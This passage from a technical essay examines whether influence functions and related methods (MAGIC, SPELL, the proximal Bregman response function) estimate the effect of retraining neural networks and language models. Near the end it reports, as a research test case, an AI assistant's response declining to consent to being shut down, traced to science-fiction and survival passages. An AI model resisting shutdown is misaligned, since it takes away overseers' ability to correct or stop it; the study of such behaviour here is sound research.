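Their method gives each training example a weight that multiplies the example's gradient at every step where it appears, and treats the whole training run as one function from these weights to the final test loss. It then works backward from the last step to the first, using the chain rule to add up each weight's effect on the test loss. This gives the exact derivative for that run without using the inverse Hessian, whether or not training reached a minimum.

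The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6 shows the difference. One gradient step of size 0.5 from θ = 0 moves θ to 1.5. If 6 had zero weight, the step would reach only 0.5, so the true shift is −1. Differentiating through the step also gives −1. The standard formula, applied at θ = 1.5, gives (1.5 − 6)/3 = −1.5, because it assumes that training has finished.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by retraining without each of many random subsets of the training data. For each test example, they calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across these subsets, then averaged over test examples. With a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the images removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing method scored 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.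 One of those methods was EK-FAC, an efficient approximation to the influence function that Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models.

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and the effect of removing 500 is easier to measure than the effect of removing one. The test also favours MAGIC in one respect, because methods such as EK-FAC do not follow the training run that the test holds fixed.

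Even so, MAGIC's accuracy is evidence that the first-order approximation did not cause the earlier failures. MAGIC also makes a first-order approximation, and in these networks it was good enough for small removals. The standard estimates more likely fail because of how they calculate the derivative, including the assumption that training has reached a minimum. This conclusion applies only to training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights. Many standard procedures do not, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to use modified versions. MAGIC also became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

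Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later reported somewhat lower figures for CIFAR-10 in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They retrained 300 models for each removal size and repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ten random seeds. They also fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

Their main aim was to reduce the computation MAGIC requires. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every test example, and each pass takes three to five times as long as training the model. A single pass can also compute scores for a weighted combination of many test examples, and their method, SPELL, estimates the individual scores from a limited number of these combinations. The table gives the average rank correlations for 500 test examples.

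| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Cutting the number of backward passes to a fifth therefore roughly halved the accuracy. For now, close agreement with retraining is practical mainly for explaining a few predictions of a model that can be trained several times. The TinyStories result also covers only fine-tuning, so, like the dog and fish scores, it leaves out the influence of the pretraining data.

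### Recent tests on language models

Two recent studies trained language models from scratch and used retraining to check a weaker claim, that influence scores can find the relevant data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without sentences containing a given grammatical construction. They kept the test cases that a model got right only when trained on those sentences, and checked whether the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction.

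With the best approximation, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the same construction as the test case when the test case was a sentence such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", only 30% did, compared with 100% for a keyword search. Many of the top-ranked sentences without the construction were still related to the test case.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports retraining a model of 67 million parameters 270 times, with different groups of sentences removed from the training data. It cautions that this check does not show that the scores predict how large the effect of a removal will be. The same check on a much larger model would have exceeded the study's computing budget.

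## What do influence scores measure, if not the effect of retraining?

Bae and colleagues argue that when influence scores for deep networks disagree with retraining, the scores are mostly good estimates of a different quantity. They split the disagreement into five parts and measured each one. Most of it came from differences between that quantity and the effect of retraining, and little came from errors in approximating the quantity.

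### Five steps from retraining to an influence score

Bae and colleagues trained a network and chose 20 training examples at random. For each example, they computed a chain of six models. The first is a network retrained without the example, starting from the original random parameters, and the last is the model that the influence formula predicts. Each model differs from the one before it in one respect. The distance between neighbouring models, defined as the average difference between their outputs on the training set, measures the effect of that change.

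| Part of the disagreement | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from the trained parameters, not the original random ones |
| Proximity gap | A penalty on distance from the trained parameters, equivalent to damping, joins the loss |
| Non-convergence gap | A loss that the trained parameters already minimise replaces the training loss |
| Linearisation error | A linear network and a quadratic loss replace the real ones |
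| Solver error | An iterative approximation replaces the exact matrix inverse |

The warm-start gap arises because a deep network's risk has many minima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting parameters. For example, suppose a linear model has two parameters that both start at 0. Training example A has features (1, 0), example B has features (0, 1), and both have a target of 1. Training moves the parameters to (1, 1).

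Retraining without B from (0, 0) gives (1, 0), so the model predicts 0 for B. Retraining without B from (1, 1), a warm start, changes nothing because the model already fits A perfectly, so it still predicts 1 for B. The influence formula gives the same result as the warm start. The gradient of the loss on B is zero at (1, 1), so B's influence is zero, even though the model learned its second parameter from B alone.

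The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before it reaches a minimum. If training in the earlier example, with the numbers 1, 2 and 6, stopped at an estimate of 1.5, retraining from there without the 6 would leave the estimate at 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The 6 would appear to have no effect, but further training with the 6 still in the data would have raised the estimate to 3. Retraining combines the effect of further training with the effect of removing the 6, and here the two cancel.

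### The proximal Bregman response function

To exclude the effect of longer training, Bae and colleagues replace the loss on each training example with a Bregman divergence. If yˢ is the trained network's output for example i and y is the new output, the divergence is

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output. For the usual losses it is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For the squared error (y − t)²/2, it simplifies to (y − yˢ)²/2. The correct answer t drops out, and the trained network's own prediction takes its place.

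The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where f(θ, x) is the network's output for input x, θˢ are the trained parameters and λ is the damping. Setting ε to −1/n represents removing z. The middle term then favours a higher loss on z, while the other two terms penalise changes in the network's predictions on the training set and in its parameters. In other words, the PBRF describes a network that fits z slightly worse but otherwise changes as little as possible.

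For the three numbers, with no damping, the PBRF moves the estimate from 1.5 to −0.75 when it removes the 6. The direction is right, but the new estimate is lower than every number in the data, so it is clearly not the result of retraining. The influence formula gives 0. The difference between 0 and −0.75 is the linearisation error, which is large here because the 6 is a third of the data.

### How closely do the scores match it?

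Only linearisation and solver errors separate an influence estimate from the PBRF. Bae and colleagues found that these errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps for most networks. In one analysis of a network that predicts the strength of concrete, however, the solver error was 0.017, larger than the proximity gap of 0.002. The warm-start and non-convergence gaps were each about 0.08.

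They also compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with the results of retraining and with the PBRF, using a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the Pearson and rank correlations. The first network is fully connected and the others are convolutional.

| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
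| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from 20 removals per network. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation of 0.81 is about 0.57 to 0.92. The estimates still match the PBRF much better than they match either kind of retraining. The removed examples were random, which makes this a harder test than the earlier tests that used only the most influential examples.

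Bae and colleagues found that longer training reduced the non-convergence gap and that more weight decay reduced all five gaps and errors. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with network depth.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile but are "giving accurate answers to a different question". The evidence supports the claim about accuracy. But they constructed the PBRF as the quantity the formula approximates, so the close match mainly shows that the approximation is good and does not show that the PBRF is worth knowing.

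### Is the PBRF what users want to know?

Someone trying to understand a model may well want to know how retraining would change it. According to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), people usually assume that the scores help them correct a prediction by removing or editing the training examples responsible for it and then retraining. They can't learn from the PBRF whether that would work.

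One reply is that a change near the final parameters still shows what kind of information the model draws from a given type of training data, although the scores would miss data that caused a sudden change earlier in training. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for the formation of complex circuits inside a network, and they do not test how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they care about. Bae and colleagues add that some uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require the exact result of retraining.

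I think the objection is weak for the non-convergence gap and strong for the warm-start gap. Few users want a score that includes the effect of training longer, so excluding it makes the score more useful. But in the example with A and B, the warm start hides that the model learned its prediction for B entirely from B. A user who asks where a prediction came from would want to know that.

### Training as a random process

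Training is random, so each run draws one model from a distribution of possible models, and removing a training example changes that distribution. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that an attribution method should predict this change rather than the outcome of a single run.

Removing a training example may change the spread of predictions as well as their average. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Scores based on averages would understate the second example's importance.

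On this view, leave-one-out retraining is valid but noisy. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that detecting the change takes many runs. This fits the near-zero agreement that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found between separate leave-one-out tests. Noise is less likely to explain all of the mismatch that Bae and colleagues found, because they reused the original starting parameters and, for the first two-thirds of retraining, the same data order. But small differences can grow during training, so some noise may have remained.

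Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without assuming a convex risk or a single minimum. They differentiate through the training run, as MAGIC does. Let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to a small reduction in the weight of z. If each training step uses all the data and has size η, r changes as follows:

new r = old r + η (∇L(z, θ) − H × old r).

Once the parameters have settled, r stops changing when H r = ∇L(z, θ), so r = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). This is the influence formula, with the opposite sign because the weight of z is falling. With η = 1, the update has the same form as the procedure Koh and Liang used to approximate the inverse Hessian.

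The full proof covers training on random batches with steps that shrink at a suitable rate. It assumes, among other things, that training converges to a local minimum. If the risk is flat in some directions at that minimum, r can also have a component along those directions that influence functions don't capture, but this made little difference in the tests. On the concrete data, the correlation between influence estimates and derivatives computed through the training run reached about 90% late in training.

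This seems to conflict with the tests in which MAGIC predicted retraining far better than standard influence estimates did. But the proof describes what happens as training continues indefinitely, and the networks in those tests may have been far from that limit. The 90% figure comes from a small regression task. The standard methods in the MAGIC tests also approximated the Hessian.

### Different definitions give different rankings

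Attribution methods often rank the same training examples differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that this disagreement need not mean that any method is inaccurate. A score is well defined only once someone specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and the process that produces a new model from that change. Methods that differ in any of these estimate different quantities.

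To separate this effect from estimation error, they used a regularised logistic regression on small images of clothing. Its training loss has a single minimum, so they could calculate the effects almost exactly. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What differed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Test loss and the model's raw score for the correct class | 0.41 |
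| Change to the example | Removing it and adding a large extra weight (0.1) | 0.77 |
| Training process | One training step and five training steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One training step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

A τ of 0.41 means that switching between test loss and raw class score reversed the order of about 30% of pairs, even though the model and data stayed the same. A τ of 0.04 means that the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings put about 52% of pairs in the same order, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Still, 38% of the examples in the top 5% of one ranking were also in the top 5% of the other, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

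The choice of behaviour also mattered in a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. They tested how well each method found the corrupted examples, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.1 and perfect detection scores 1. When they measured influence on the answer, the methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers. When they measured influence on the explanation, the same methods scored only 0.11 to 0.13 on wrong answers but did better at finding mismatched explanations.

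Influence functions may still be inaccurate in deep networks. But these results mean that comparing influence scores with retraining, or comparing two methods, is informative about accuracy only if both sides define influence the same way.

### Are high-scoring examples relevant in language models?

Retraining a large language model is rarely feasible, so researchers often read the highest-scoring texts and judge whether they are relevant. A text can resemble a model's response in wording or in meaning, much as the dog and fish images can be close in pixel distance or similar in learned features.

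In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four pretrained language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They checked their estimates against the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. They then searched at least ten million passages of training text for those with the most influence on chosen responses.

In one response, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the response but had little or no connection to its meaning. One, about Anglican bishops in colonial America, contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal talks with a crew that is about to leave it. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These two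 passages shared few words with the response but had a related theme.

Grosse and colleagues consistently found this shift towards more abstract similarity as models grew. Later summaries can omit it. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, write that the 2023 work found that surface features drive influence, which fits the smaller models but not the largest one.

Grosse and colleagues also filtered the examples they displayed. They usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few words; these often looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether the passages reflected errors or real influence. The displayed examples may therefore look more relevant than the raw rankings, although paid readers who reviewed top passages for seven responses found most of the passages relevant.

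Even in the largest model, influence depended heavily on word order. Grosse and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They measured how much various training sentences would raise the probability of the name given the words before it. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

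Translations showed the same effect. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Reversing the order reduced its influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network represents words it has already read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so what it learns in one set of layers does not carry over to the other. They also caution that models might learn to generalise across word orders through processes that influence functions can't detect.

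Reading the top passages cannot show that the model learned the behaviour from texts like them. The retraining experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models trained with and without the relevant texts. The experiments covered facts and grammar, using training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative context, the largest model chose the correct sentence 86% of the time. When trained without the relevant sentences, it was correct 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

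They compared three approximations. GradSim compares gradients without a Hessian, TrackStar estimates curvature from the correlations among gradients, and K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was consistently weakest. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, though some only indirectly. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself".

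The top-ranked sentences that did contain the construction often used the same key word as the test sentence. For words like "anymore", about 30% used a different word of the same type, compared with fewer than 3% for reflexives such as "himself". Influence therefore extended to other words of the same type in some constructions but hardly at all in others.

These percentages come from a favourable test. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version of it. Someone investigating an ordinary model output would usually have no such pair, and for reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not work well enough. The study also used only one random seed for training, so the results do not show how much the rankings vary between runs.

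Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did in models trained on Wikipedia. Errors in the scores explain at most part of these low figures, because removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The model may have learned or guessed many of these facts from other text.

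With K-FAC, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names. This resembles the Astrobia result, where a name had influence without the fact attached to it. Another sign of surface matching is that 22% of the top-ranked texts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their score normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.
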